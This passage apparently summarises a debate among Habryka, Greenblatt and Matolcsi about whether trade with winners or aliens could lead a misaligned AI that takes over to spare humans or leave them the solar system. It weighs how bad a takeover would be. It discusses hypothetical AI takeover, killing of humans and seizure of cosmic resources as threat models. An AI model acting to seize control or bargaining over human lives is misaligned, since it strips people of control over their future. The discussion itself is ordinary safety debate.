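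Habryka thought the argument had little bearing on what anyone should do now. In his view, trade multiplies the value of success, because people who win can use part of their universe to help those who lost. But somebody has to win first, so the best course is still to make winning as likely as possible. For the same reason, he had not considered the details of such trades a high priority.

He also questioned whether a rescue was the best use of the winners' resources. If they wanted more people to experience surviving, they could simulate Earths of their own. He said similar reasoning would let him win an argument about how fast AI will develop by promising to simulate many Earths where it develops slowly. Greenblatt replied that trade can stop a real AI from killing people in base reality, while simulating an Earth does nothing for those people.

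Habryka's description fits offers from human survivors well. When p is small, halving it roughly halves the largest concession those offers can secure. The description fits offers from aliens less well, since competent aliens might rescue people even if civilizations like humanity always fail. Greenblatt raised this possibility, though he thought relying on it would be even worse. Habryka disagreed but said he had not thought about it very hard.

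Winning is better than losing in either case, but how much better can affect how much risk someone accepts. To a person who cares only about people alive today, a takeover that kills half of them is half as bad as one that kills everyone, so she might accept twice the risk of a takeover for the same benefit, such as an earlier cure for cancer. Greenblatt does not think such differences should matter much in practice. He wrote in Redwood Research's post that most people should act about the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity or 90%.

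People who care mainly about the long-term future would consider almost everything lost in an AI takeover, even if nobody died. Habryka objected to describing a takeover as something that kills billions, because losing a few billion people would undo only a few decades of population growth, whereas a takeover ends humanity's future. Greenblatt offered to add that humanity would lose control over its future. Matolcsi, who is partly sympathetic to this view, also called it a huge tragedy to keep the Earth and lose the rest of the universe. If value is proportional to resources, the whole solar system is only about 10⁻²⁴ of what people could have had.

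Greenblatt, who also cares mostly about the long term, considers a misaligned takeover worse than human extinction in a pandemic. After a pandemic, other primates might evolve and build a new civilization, and he would expect better of it than of the AIs. But he is not sure that most people care so much about scale, and he doubts they would consider it extremely bad if AIs took the stars and left humans in control of the solar system. He thinks trade could probably secure that outcome, because the AI would give up much less by leaving people the solar system than by forgoing the violence that helps it win.
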